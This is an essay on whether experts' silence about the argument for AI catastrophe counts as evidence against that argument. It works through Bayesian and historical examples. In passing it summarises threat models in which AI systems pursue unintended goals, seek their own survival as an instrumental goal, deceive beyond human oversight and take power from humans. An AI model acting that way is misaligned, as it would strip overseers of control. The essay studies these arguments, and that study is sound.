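# Inferring the weakness of an argument from experts' failure to take it up

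## What the inference is and where it has been made

People who cannot judge an argument for themselves often look at how the relevant experts have responded to it, treating endorsements as evidence for it and refutations as evidence against it. Often the experts have done neither, and many people then conclude that the argument is weak, because someone qualified would have taken it up by now if it were any good. Since about 2010, people have made this inference from silence about the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe.

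The same reasoning is common in daily life. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in an op-ed for the Illinois Times, recalls telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen a great deal in two decades. The friend denied it on the grounds that he would have heard about it by now. He was wrong; poverty had fallen, but the news had barely covered it. Goldberg compares him with a sports fan who fears that the team will trade its star player, sees no news of a trade, and concludes that the player is still there. The fan's conclusion is reasonable because reporters would have been quick to report a trade.

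Applied to experts and arguments, the inference looks like this:

1. If the argument were sound, the relevant experts would probably have taken it up by now.
2. The relevant experts have not taken it up.
3. So the argument is probably not sound.

An argument is sound when its premises are true and support its conclusion. Uptake is an expert's public engagement with the argument, including endorsing, developing or refuting it. Silence is the absence of uptake, whatever the cause. Someone who makes the inference lowers their credence that the argument is sound. Credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, which philosophers usually put on a scale from 0 to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) explains.

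Most of the difficulty with the inference is in the claim that experts would have taken up a sound argument. People who find this claim obvious usually have in mind some version of the marketplace of ideas, the view that when ideas compete openly, the true or well-supported ones tend to prevail.

A catastrophe argument is any argument that advanced AI carries a substantial risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The argument that experts have supposedly ignored can be very short. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse a version with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Dung gives a more detailed version in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, arguing that by 2100 it will be possible to build AI that could overpower humanity, and that somebody will build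 it, given the incentives and how badly people coordinate. On Dung's account, making such a system pursue its designers' intended goals looks like a hard technical problem, so some of these systems will have other goals, and taking power away from humans is useful for a wide range of other goals.

### Cowen's missing paper

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen, of George Mason University, asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for the leading attempt to publish a canonical paper on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) in a refereed science journal. The paper was to have a formal model or a calibration of some sort, and to work toward showing that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4's answer was that no single paper was canonical. It listed a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which had no formal calibration,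 and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was a book, not a journal article. Cowen read this as not far from "nothing, there is no such paper" in *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution.

A chatbot is a weak tool for a literature search. Cowen anticipated this objection and pointed out that chatbots tend to invent references rather than report that none exist. He had also asked several "people who ought to know", and the only concrete answer he got was an immediate "zero". He had not seen Scott Alexander or Zvi Mowshowitz, two prolific bloggers on AI risk, point to such a paper or complain that there was none, though both cite heavily on other subjects.

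Cowen gave two reasons why a paper modelling the risk from AI ought to exist. If the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent, or 80, or even 30, someone should be able to model the basic mechanics. And people who believe the whole future is at stake should be "obsessed" with producing such a model, if only to convince everyone else in a form scientists recognise. He granted that top journals can be closed or unfair, but said that authors could then post the paper online with its referee reports and try a lesser journal. He then invited a young reader to forget about AI for a moment and imagine any field with so few refereed, model-based papers, and asked, "what would you infer from that absence?"

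He left the question open, saying that none of this means the claims about extreme risk are wrong. He called the exercise "a kind of propaedeutic", a preparation for reading the literature. In an addendum he mentioned some papers he had looked at and judged "not close to counting".

The next month he repeated the challenge on the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, in an episode he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023). *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes the main passages. Cowen said that in about twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done." With COVID or climate change, he said, people can look at the models, decide whether they like them, and see them tested against data. He said he did not want to dismiss any idea, and he invited people worried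 about AI to "join the discourse of science".

Cowen pointed to the lack of a peer-reviewed model showing a high risk, rather than a lack of uptake in general, and he blamed the believers for not writing one. His version of the inference therefore assumes that a high risk can be modelled, and that people who believed in it would have modelled it and got the result through peer review. One commenter under the forum post disputed the first assumption, arguing that so little is known about where the technology leads, or what an AGI would want, that any mathematical model would be "pretense of knowledge". Another commenter had built a small model in which alignment improves at first, then drops sharply once the AI's skill at deception outgrows human oversight. By that commenter's account, Cowen agreed that the model was cool but not real evidence.

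The gap Cowen pointed to has since narrowed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers a formal model with rough numbers. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) reports that Jascha Bareis and colleagues found 81 peer-reviewed papers to review, and that many of the claims in them were unsubstantiated. Yglesias's *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026) reports that Cowen was still challenging the worriers in September 2026, by then asking for predictions that one could invest in.

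### Chalmers and the neglected explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers had noticed a similar absence thirteen years before Cowen's post, and blamed academics for it. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) examines an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers set this out as three premises: there will be human-level AI; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if no disaster, deliberate prevention or other obstacle gets in the way.

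This argument is a precursor of the catastrophe argument. It supports the premise that AI will become extremely powerful, but leaves open whether that would be good or bad. Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases among the potential benefits and "an end to the human race" among the potential dangers.

Chalmers wrote that one might expect philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to find the idea of great interest, but that in practice they had not. Good was an eminent academic, yet his article had gone largely unappreciated. The later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books, and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a small independent nonprofit. A footnote lists a handful of academic exceptions, including Bostrom. Chalmers gave one sentence of explanation, suggesting that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" might have caused the resistance.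 "I think this resistance is a shame," he wrote, because the idea was clearly important.

He tried to remedy this by stating the argument so explicitly that opponents could see which premise they had to deny, and by bringing it to the attention of philosophers and scientists. He succeeded at least in getting their attention. Two special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* followed, with more than twenty solicited commentaries, as their guest editor describes in *Introduction* (Awret, 2012).

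Chalmers had worked through the argument and thought it deserved to be taken seriously, so the silence puzzled him. Cowen, by contrast, was addressing a newcomer who had not yet read the debate and had little evidence besides that silence. The two also disagree about whether academics would have taken up a good argument of this kind. Chalmers guesses that his colleagues stayed away because the idea seemed speculative, but he gives no evidence that they did so for this reason rather than from a considered low opinion of the argument. An idea may also seem speculative because it has little support, in which case the people who avoid it are responding to a real defect.

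In the spring of 2023, Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical statement of the argument for AI doom, with premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) that people who expect ruin get there by updating on many lines of evidence, which they weigh differently, rather than by a crisp deduction. According to Erhardt's *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (2023), Chalmers had also discussed the matter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the argument's best-known proponent, and was still unclear how it "fits together into an argument". This complicates the claim that experts ignored an argument, because a loose body of considerations is harder to refute or build on than a list of premises, and easier to ignore. A sceptic can fairly reply that proponents had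 twenty years to write such a list.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came closest to stating the inference outright. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. One of his reasons was its lack of impressive endorsements. He wrote that the institute's claims had enormous implications, and that a group that made a good case for them "ought to be able to get more impressive endorsements". He was criticizing how well the institute argued, which is not quite the same as whether its argument was sound. He also set out three objections to the reasoning itself.

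The institute's representatives gave an example of the opposite inference from silence. They told GiveWell (2011) that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for "a good intellectual rebuttal" to their ideas, found none, and became a donor. Experts who stay silent about an argument neither endorse nor rebut it, so if the lack of endorsements counts against the argument, the lack of rebuttals should count in its favor.

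### Five kinds of silence

An expert who has published nothing about an argument may be in any of five states. From outside they look alike.

| State | The expert's view of the argument | Disagreement with someone who accepts it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never met the argument | None | No |
| Screened it out | None, or a guess from its appearance | Not about its content |
| Examined and rejected it | A premise or a step fails | Yes |
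| Examined it and suspended judgement | Undecided | Yes, in a milder form |
| Accepted it without saying so | It is sound | No |

The last column uses the simplest definition of disagreement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which two people disagree about a claim when one believes it and the other disbelieves it or suspends judgement. A person who has never met the claim has taken none of these attitudes. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that such a person is not agnostic. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it either. Starting to think about a question is not enough to count as suspending judgement. In one of Friedman's cases, a reader begins to wonder whether Friedman's mother served on a jury in 1970, the plumber calls, and the reader drops the question for good.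 That reader has not suspended judgement, and neither has a researcher who reads two pages of a long essay on AI risk and goes back to a grant application.

Many AI researchers may never have encountered the argument in detail. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and reports that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will mostly seek some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's table, in which 63 per cent had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it, leaving 37 per cent who knew at least a little. On either count, most respondents hardly knew one of the argument's main steps, at least under that name. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so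 the numbers are rough.

Screening means deciding from surface features, before evaluating an argument, whether it deserves one's time. Chalmers's remark about speculative flavour explains experts' neglect as screening. GiveWell (2010) also described screening, in a blog post which said that the risks and upsides of AI deserve serious discussion and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". Someone who laughs off an argument presumably has low credence in it, and so disagrees with it in a loose sense. But the low credence comes from the kind of argument it appeared to be, and would have been the same if the details had been better or worse.

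From the time Karnofsky first heard the institute's argument, it seemed to him to skip important steps. But he stayed out of the detailed debate for a long time because he suspected he had misunderstood something and thought others were better qualified. A count of published objections from those years would therefore not have included his.

Experts can also accept an argument without saying so. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and presumably most of them have never written about the subject. Their agreement doesn't amount to accepting a catastrophe argument, since 43 per cent of the same sample also agreed that such risks are overstated, but it would be wrong to count them all as silent dissenters.

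### Doubting the argument and doubting its conclusion

A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose experts are silent because they examined the catastrophe argument and found a hole in it. Their silence is then evidence against the argument, and how far it bears on the danger itself is a separate matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula that connects the two. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound:

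P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The probability of the catastrophe is its probability if the argument is sound, times the chance that the argument is sound, plus its probability if the argument is flawed, times the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and his co-authors had in mind arguments that a catastrophe is unlikely. If a report puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, the real probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

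The formula works the same way for an alarming argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound argument for catastrophe would justify putting the risk at 30 per cent, and that someone would still put it at 2 per cent if the argument were flawed. If they have a credence of one half that the argument is sound, their overall estimate is 16 per cent. If the experts' silence lowers that credence to one tenth, the estimate falls to 4.8 per cent. Even a conclusive refutation would leave the 2 per cent, which rests on other grounds.

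Cowen's remark that the claims about extreme risk might still be right is consistent with this arithmetic. People can also accept the conclusion without accepting any particular argument for it. In May 2023, a few weeks after his post, many of the most notable AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement ended the silence about the risk, but nobody can tell from a signature which argument, if any, the signatory had examined.

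## When silence counts as evidence

Experts' silence is evidence against an argument only if they would have been less likely to stay silent had the argument been sound. The strength of the evidence depends on how much less likely their silence would have been, which people who make this inference rarely specify.

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how a credence should change with new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 30 per cent, for example, corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. For an argument and the experts' silence about it, the rule is:

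P(sound | silence) / P(unsound | silence) = P(sound) / P(unsound) × P(silence | sound) / P(silence | unsound)

The odds after learning of the silence equal the odds beforehand times the last fraction, which is the likelihood ratio of silence. A ratio of 1 leaves credence where it was, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio above 1 raises it. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, illustrate a ratio of 1 with Bertrand Russell's teapot, which is supposed to orbit the Sun and to be too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Nobody has evidence of the teapot, but nobody would have any if it were there, so the lack of evidence is no reason to change one's mind. (The reason for doubting the teapot is that it was very improbable to begin with.)

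Suppose someone starts with a credence of 30 per cent that an argument is sound. Experts in the field read widely and speak up when they find a good argument, so they would stay silent about a sound one only 20 per cent of the time. They mostly ignore bad arguments, so the figure for an unsound one is 95 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the starting odds by this gives odds of about 0.09, which is a credence of about 8 per cent.

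Now suppose hardly anyone in the field reads arguments of this kind. A sound argument would meet with silence 90 per cent of the time and an unsound one 98 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 0.92, so credence that the argument is sound falls only to about 28 per cent.

These figures are invented, but both people have observed the same empty literature, and their estimates differ by twenty points only because they believe different things about the field. The starting credence also matters. Someone who had worked through the argument, as Chalmers had with the intelligence explosion, and thought it 80 per cent likely to be sound would still think it about 46 per cent likely after learning that an attentive field had ignored it.

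### Whether anybody looked

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the common motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false. Donald Rumsfeld used the motto about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. Stephens gives the example of someone in a cabin who looks outside for bear tracks in the snow and finds none.

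The argument needs three assumptions. The person must not already be certain that a bear has visited. Tracks must be evidence of a bear, meaning they are more probable if a bear has visited than if none has. And the person must take into account everything else they know. Since the probabilities of tracks and of no tracks add up to 1, the second assumption implies that smooth snow is more probable if no bear has visited. So smooth snow lowers the probability that one has. This holds however slightly a bear's visit raises the probability of tracks, and Stephens points out that the result leaves open how far one's credence should move.

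Stephens then adds a friend who is staying in the cabin and likes to cover up bear tracks. The snow will now be smooth whether or not a bear has been there, so the absence of tracks is no longer evidence that no bear came, even though tracks would have been evidence that one did. A less thorough friend would only weaken the inference. If a bear leaves visible tracks nine times in ten and the friend covers them half the time, smooth snow has a probability of 0.55 after a bear's visit, compared with 0.1 without the friend.

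The inference also fails if the person never looks outside, because their chance of seeing tracks is then about zero with or without a bear. Stephens likewise argues that if nobody has studied whether a drug has harmful side effects, the lack of evidence of harm is not even slight evidence that the drug is safe.

For expert silence to count as evidence, experts must have examined the argument, and the person making the inference must have looked for uptake. Cowen did look, to some extent. But if no expert has examined the argument, the journals will contain nothing about it whether it is sound or not, and searching them harder will not help. Experts may have good reasons not to examine it, such as the time it takes. Journals that refused every paper on the subject would also hide any work experts had done on it. Cowen's suggestion that authors post rejected papers online would make that work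 harder to hide.

How much an unsuccessful search should count depends on how likely it was to succeed. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, works this out for archaeology. Let α be the chance that searchers detect a trace of something if a trace exists, and let q be the chance that a stray trace is present even though the thing itself never was. If the real thing always leaves traces, the probability of finding nothing is 1 − α when it was there and 1 − αq when it was not. Wallach divides the second by the first, the other way up from the ratio above, so that a larger number means stronger evidence of absence:

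(1 − αq) / (1 − α)

For a rare fossil, with α and q both at 0.1, the result is 1.1. For a careful excavation of a place where people may have lived, with α at 0.8, it is 4.6. Inverted for comparison, the attentive field's figure is 4.75 and the inattentive field's is 1.09. The attentive field's silence is therefore about as strong as evidence as a careful excavation that finds nothing, and the inattentive field's silence is about as strong as a failure to find a rare fossil.

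The absence of remains at an excavation can be strong evidence. In the early 1930s the archaeologist Judith Marquet-Krause dug at et-Tell, the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai, and found nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. Many scholars concluded that the conquest of Ai described in the Book of Joshua had not happened. But Wallach warns that such an inference applies only to the place searched. For years, archaeologists found no human traces older than 13,500 years at many American sites and took this to support a late arrival of people in the Americas, but finds at other sites have since cast strong doubt on that date. Cowen's failure to find a refereed model is likewise evidence about the refereed literature, but much weaker evidence about books, workshops and anything else a qualified person might have produced.

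### Having found no good argument

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, study a closely related inference from "I have found no good argument for this claim" to "the claim is probably false". They take their example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, who had seen no good argument for the existence of God and regarded this as a good argument against it. They prove that such reasoning is sometimes correct.

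Write H for the claim, F for the proposition that the reasoner has not yet found a good argument for H, and Yᵢ for the proposition that exactly i good arguments for H exist, whether or not anyone has found them. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The reasoner is not certain how many good arguments exist. In symbols, yᵢ = P(Yᵢ) is less than 1 for every i.
2. The more good arguments exist, the more probable the claim is: hᵢ = P(H | Yᵢ) increases with i.
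3. The more good arguments exist, the less probable it is that the reasoner has found none: fᵢ = P(F | Yᵢ) decreases with i.
4. For a reasoner who knew how many good arguments exist, not having found one would have no further bearing on the claim: P(H | Yᵢ, F) = P(H | Yᵢ).

Under these conditions F lowers the probability of H, so that P(H | F) < P(H), as long as there are two numbers i < j for which yᵢ and yⱼ are both above zero, fᵢ > fⱼ and hᵢ < hⱼ. (The paper prints i > j at this point, which must be a slip, since it contradicts the second and third conditions.)

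Failing to find a good argument for a claim is evidence against the claim because it makes it more likely that few such arguments exist, and the claim is less probable if few exist. Suppose there is either no good argument for a claim or exactly one, with equal probability, and the claim has a probability of 10 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. Its overall probability is then 35 per cent. If a thorough search with a 30 per cent chance of missing an existing argument finds nothing, the probability that a good argument exists falls from 50 to 23 per cent, and the probability of the claim falls from 35 to about 22 per cent.

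If nobody has searched, as with Stephens's unopened door, the third condition fails. Someone who has not looked is certain to have found nothing, however many good arguments there are, so fᵢ equals 1 for every i. A constant value would satisfy a looser reading of the condition, which requires only that fᵢ never goes up, but the theorem still would not apply because it needs at least one pair with fᵢ > fⱼ. In the example, the probability of the claim stays at 35 per cent.

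The theorem fits expert silence less neatly than its title suggests. It concerns the probability of a conclusion, such as the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, not the soundness of a particular argument. It also concerns arguments that the reasoner has failed to find, whereas the catastrophe argument has been in print for years. Experts' silence can count as F only if they examined the available arguments and found none of them good. Silence from an expert who never encountered the argument, or only glanced at it, does not meet this condition, and for an expert who privately accepted it, F is false.

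### The missing refutations

In the years when people were drawing conclusions from AI researchers' silence about the catastrophe argument, the researchers published few endorsements of it and few refutations. If silence is evidence, the lack of refutations should count against the critics, which is how Jaan Tallinn saw it.

The theorem applies equally well if H is replaced by its negation, which Eva and Hartmann call the most pressing objection to their own result. If an atheist can reason from the lack of good arguments for God's existence, a believer can reason in the same way from the lack of good arguments against it. Eva and Hartmann accept that this severely restricts the inference. People who count the missing arguments on only one side are guilty of what they call "selective epistemic vision", because they have reached a conclusion without considering all the relevant evidence.

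The likelihood ratio already takes both absences into account, because silent experts have neither endorsed nor refuted the argument. The symmetry objection is then about the 0.95 in the attentive field, the probability that an unsound argument meets with silence. That figure assumes that experts who reliably notice and welcome good arguments almost never bother to answer bad ones. Suppose they answer them more often, while a sound argument still meets with silence 20 per cent of the time. From a starting credence of 30 per cent, the results are:

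| Chance that experts take up an unsound argument | Likelihood ratio of silence | Credence after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | 0.21 | 8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.4 | 15 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 1 | 30 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 2 | 46 per cent |

In the last row, silence is evidence that the argument is sound. Experts there refute nine bad arguments in ten, so their not responding to this one is some reason to think they could not find a flaw in it.

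Which row is realistic depends on the argument. Refuting an obscure bad argument takes effort and earns little credit, so the first row is plausible for an argument that few people have heard of. Mathematicians, for example, leave most amateur proofs of famous theorems unanswered, and nobody takes this as a sign that the proofs work. The first row is less plausible once an argument is famous, has alarmed the public and has begun to influence governments, because a researcher who could show where it goes wrong would have good reason to do so. Experts' silence can therefore mean something different as an argument becomes better known.

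Eva and Hartmann allow an exception to the symmetry when a reasoner has views about what arguments there could be for a claim but none about possible arguments against it. Hanson thought existence claims are generally like this. Nobody has an independent proof that there are no green goblins, and the case against them is only that there is no good reason to believe in them. If that is right, a person who considers only the arguments for goblins has left nothing out. Eva and Hartmann present this view as controversial and do not commit to it.

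Someone might defend the inference from silence by arguing that the people predicting a catastrophe are making the extraordinary claim, so the burden of proof is on them and critics do not need to publish anything.

The inference still fails, for two reasons. First, unlike the claim that goblins exist, the catastrophe claim can have independent arguments against it. Someone might show that AI systems will not become powerful enough, or that making them pursue the intended goals is easier than it looks. Second, the critics also have positive claims to defend, for instance that a workable method for controlling very capable systems exists or will exist in time. Whether a claim has the form "there is" or "there is not" depends a good deal on its wording.

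The other problem is that a burden of proof belongs in the starting credence. If catastrophes of this kind are improbable in the absence of argument, a careful person will start low, perhaps at 5 per cent. In the inattentive field, the experts' silence then lowers that to 4.6 per cent. This person may be right to doubt the argument, but nearly all of the doubt was there before they asked what the experts had said. Someone who starts low because nobody has made the case, and then lowers the figure again for the same reason, is counting the same thing twice.

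### Historians and newspaper readers

Historians have long argued from silence, concluding that an event never happened because a chronicler does not mention it. In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew analysed such arguments with Bayes' rule, and Milstead sets out the method in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018). McGrew asks how probable it is that the author would have noticed the event if it had happened, that an author who noticed it would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived and come to historians' attention. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a minimum estimate of how likely historians were to have a record of the event if it had happened.

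The product of the three probabilities shrinks faster than most people expect. If each is 0.9, a silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50 to 79 per cent. If each is 0.67, the silence raises it to less than 60 per cent. Wallach reports that McGrew found no upper limit in principle to the strength of an argument from silence, because the chance that an event would be recorded can be arbitrarily close to 1. For historical texts, however, that chance is typically small, so the argument has very little force.

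The method carries over to experts. If an argument is sound, somebody in the field has to come across it, read it properly, recognise that it is sound, and say so in public. Treat these as four steps, each with a probability for the field as a whole. To give a sound argument the 80 per cent chance of uptake that it has in the attentive field, each step must succeed about 95 per cent of the time. To bring the chance down to the 10 per cent of the inattentive field, it is enough for each step to succeed 56 per cent of the time. So a field where every step is more likely than not to go well can still be one whose silence means almost nothing. (A field with many members has many chances to notice a good argument, though how much this helps depends on whether their silences share a cause.)

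Milstead applies the method to an argument Walter Cassels made in the 1870s that Papias, a bishop of the early second century, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own writings are lost, so Cassels relied on the church historian Eusebius, who had read them and does not report that Papias mentioned either Gospel. The theologian J. B. Lightfoot objected that Cassels was inferring one man's ignorance from another man's silence about him. The argument now has six steps instead of three, because Eusebius too had to notice and record the evidence, and his record had to survive. If each step has a probability of 0.95, the argument is still fairly strong, but at 0.6 it barely moves the probability of Cassels's conclusion from one half.

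Part of Cowen's evidence had this structure, since he relied on what Alexander and Mowshowitz had not cited. Both cite so heavily that the extra step is probably reliable, but a newcomer who hears from a blog that experts have ignored an argument relies on several such steps.

Goldberg, the philosopher whose friend had not heard about falling poverty, has worked out when it is reasonable to think "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list five conditions. A source must cover the topic. Its coverage must be reliable, so that it would find out and report the truth. Enough time must have passed. The source must have been silent. And the person must be receptive, so that a report would have reached them. The philosopher Axel Gelfert proposed a further condition, that the news must spread beyond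 the source that first has it, but Pedersen and Kallestrup think the original conditions already imply this.

Silence can be evidence that a major accident did not happen, because news of one would spread easily. Goldberg notes in the Illinois Times that if the Eiffel Tower had collapsed, everyone would know. But he adds that this inference assumes facts that are readily observable, and the soundness of an argument is not one of them. An expert has to work through an argument to judge it, and two competent people may still disagree.

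Some of the conditions hold better than others for the catastrophe argument. The silence was real, at least in the journals, and Cowen could fairly say that twenty years was long enough. Receptivity is more doubtful for a person who doesn't follow the technical literature and would not know if a specialist had published a careful assessment. The most serious doubts concern the source and its reliability. Newspapers employ people to find out about sports trades, and they lose readers if a rival has the story first. However large and able the AI research community is, the inference would work the same way here only if some group of experts had the job of checking arguments about the long-run effects of AI and reporting what they found.

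Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, offers the most recent defence of this kind of reasoning. Levy considers how laypeople should treat objections to expert opinion, such as a video that disputes a finding in climate science. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi had argued that laypeople can trust experts only if they see the experts answer even poor objections. Levy replies that a layperson who cannot tell a good objection from a bad one cannot tell a good answer from a bad one either. Laypeople can instead reason that experts would have dealt with a good objection by now. This requires that experts would have addressed the objection if it was worth addressing, that they would have changed their minds if it was good enough, and that the layperson would have heard about the change.

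Levy limits the last of these to the broad outlines of matters that the public cares about. Nobody should assume they would have heard if specialists had revised the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. The catastrophe argument passes this test, since the press would certainly report it if most AI researchers came to expect a disaster. The difficulty is with the claim that experts would have addressed the argument if it was worth addressing. Levy derives this from the experts' general reliability, because people who did not revise their opinions in response to good objections would not be reliable. That is a good reason to trust climate scientists about the climate. AI researchers are reliable about how to build and train AI systems, but part of the disagreement between the two sides is whether they are also reliable about the consequences of systems that nobody has built yet.

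Levy also accepts that dismissing a good objection to bad science may look the same, to the person doing it, as dismissing a bad objection to good science. The reasoning supports a belief only if the experts are as responsive as the person assumes. The probabilities in Bayes' rule also depend on assumptions that may be wrong. Michael Strevens, whom Wallach discusses, thinks evidence from absence is usually less objective than other evidence, because its strength depends on background assumptions that scientists assess differently. Two people who disagree about how AI researchers spend their time will disagree about the likelihood ratio of the researchers' silence, and they cannot tell from the silence alone which of them is right.

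### Silence in conversation

In conversation, people often treat silence as agreement. Goldberg has defended a version of this idea, arguing that if someone makes a claim to your face and you could easily object, others are normally entitled to assume that you accept it. Jennifer Lackey criticises the idea in *Silence and Objecting* (2018), drawing on Charles Mills's complaint that idealised theories leave out how the world actually is, especially for oppressed people. For example, a junior employee may say nothing when the boss makes a dubious claim because objecting is too risky.

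Neither side of that debate helps much in interpreting a profession's silence. An AI researcher who has never replied to a book on AI risk is not in a conversation with its author, and nobody expects researchers to object in print to everything they disbelieve. If their silence did count as assent, it would support the catastrophe argument.

Silence is more informative when someone has asked the question directly. Young and colleagues had 325 British participants read short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the results of the government's tax reforms. When the politician had a motive to say the reforms had worked, participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed. They drew this conclusion more strongly when the politician was the finance minister, who would know the results, and when the question came up in Parliament, where, the experimenters had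 told them, lying was illegal. They drew it much less strongly when the politician was a junior member of parliament stopped in the street.

Suppose a researcher understands the catastrophe argument and works for a company that would like to reassure the public. If the researcher is asked whether the argument fails and declines to answer, that is some evidence that the researcher cannot honestly say yes. A researcher's silence is not evidence of this kind if nobody has asked.

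## Whether competition and career rewards bring sound arguments to attention

Whether experts would take up a sound argument depends partly on what they would gain by doing so. The inference from silence usually relies on the marketplace of ideas, a notion that goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that nobody should suppress an opinion by authority, because the opinion may be true and the people who want to suppress it are fallible. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a US Supreme Court justice, added the comparison with a market in a 1919 dissent, writing that the best test of a thought's truth is its power to win acceptance in competition with others.

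Mill claimed less than the inference from silence requires. He was writing about censorship, and experts can leave an argument unread without anyone censoring it. He also called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat. He thought the real advantage of a true opinion is that people will keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a favourable time. That could take centuries, whereas Cowen was asking what to conclude from about twenty years.

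### Credit for being first

Career rewards could bring sound arguments to attention much faster. Scientists want credit for discoveries, and most of the credit goes to whoever makes them first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom, the priority rule, as a way of allocating effort. A second team that makes the same discovery brings society little extra benefit. If latecomers get nothing, researchers have a reason to avoid crowded projects and look for neglected ones.

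On this view, an important, sound argument that nobody has developed is a career opportunity. The researcher who works it out and gets it past referees will found a subject. Thousands of ambitious people are looking for such openings, and only one of them has to notice. If the argument has been public for twenty years and nobody has developed it, probably many people have looked at it and decided it wasn't worth developing. This is the best case for the marketplace premise, and it does not require researchers to be noble or even especially curious.

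Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains how the desire for a prize can spread researchers across rival approaches. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build tinker-toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so high-minded chemists who each pick the better method all pick crystallography. If only model-building can solve the problem, they never solve it.

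Now suppose that the chemists are egoists who want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each chemist's chance is the probability that the method works, divided by the number of people using it. As crystallography becomes crowded, some chemists do better by switching to models. In the simplest version, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability

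p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. If N chemists are available, the number using crystallography settles near p₁N / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ is the value of p for crystallography and p₂ the value for model-building.

In an invented example, there are 100 chemists, p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.3 and k is 0.1. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the methods can work. If everyone uses crystallography, the chance of finding the structure is 50 per cent. If the chemists seek the prize, 63 end up using crystallography and 37 using models. Their chance is then 79 per cent, within half a percentage point of the best possible division of the work.

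Under the same formula, an approach in a large field with a tenth of its rival's promise will attract about a tenth as many people. Most experts will therefore ignore a promising long shot even when the incentives are working well, so their silence is no sign that anything is wrong with it. It would be more surprising if nobody had taken it up.

That happy result depends on a lone pioneer having a reasonable chance of success. Kitcher also considers methods that produce very little until a critical mass of people is working on them. Write m for the number of workers at which a method reaches its full promise. Up to that point, its chance of success is

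p × (3n² − 2n³/m) / m²

With the same 100 chemists, the same values of p, and m equal to 30, each chemist has a 0.5 per cent chance of the prize if everyone is using crystallography. A chemist who leaves to build models alone has a chance of about 0.1 per cent, so nobody leaves. The community's chance of success stays at 50 per cent, although it would be 80 per cent with at least 30 people on each method. Six chemists would have to leave together before leaving improved each one's chance of the prize. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors who can take their students with them might solve the problem, so a certain amount of local autocracy can be good for science.

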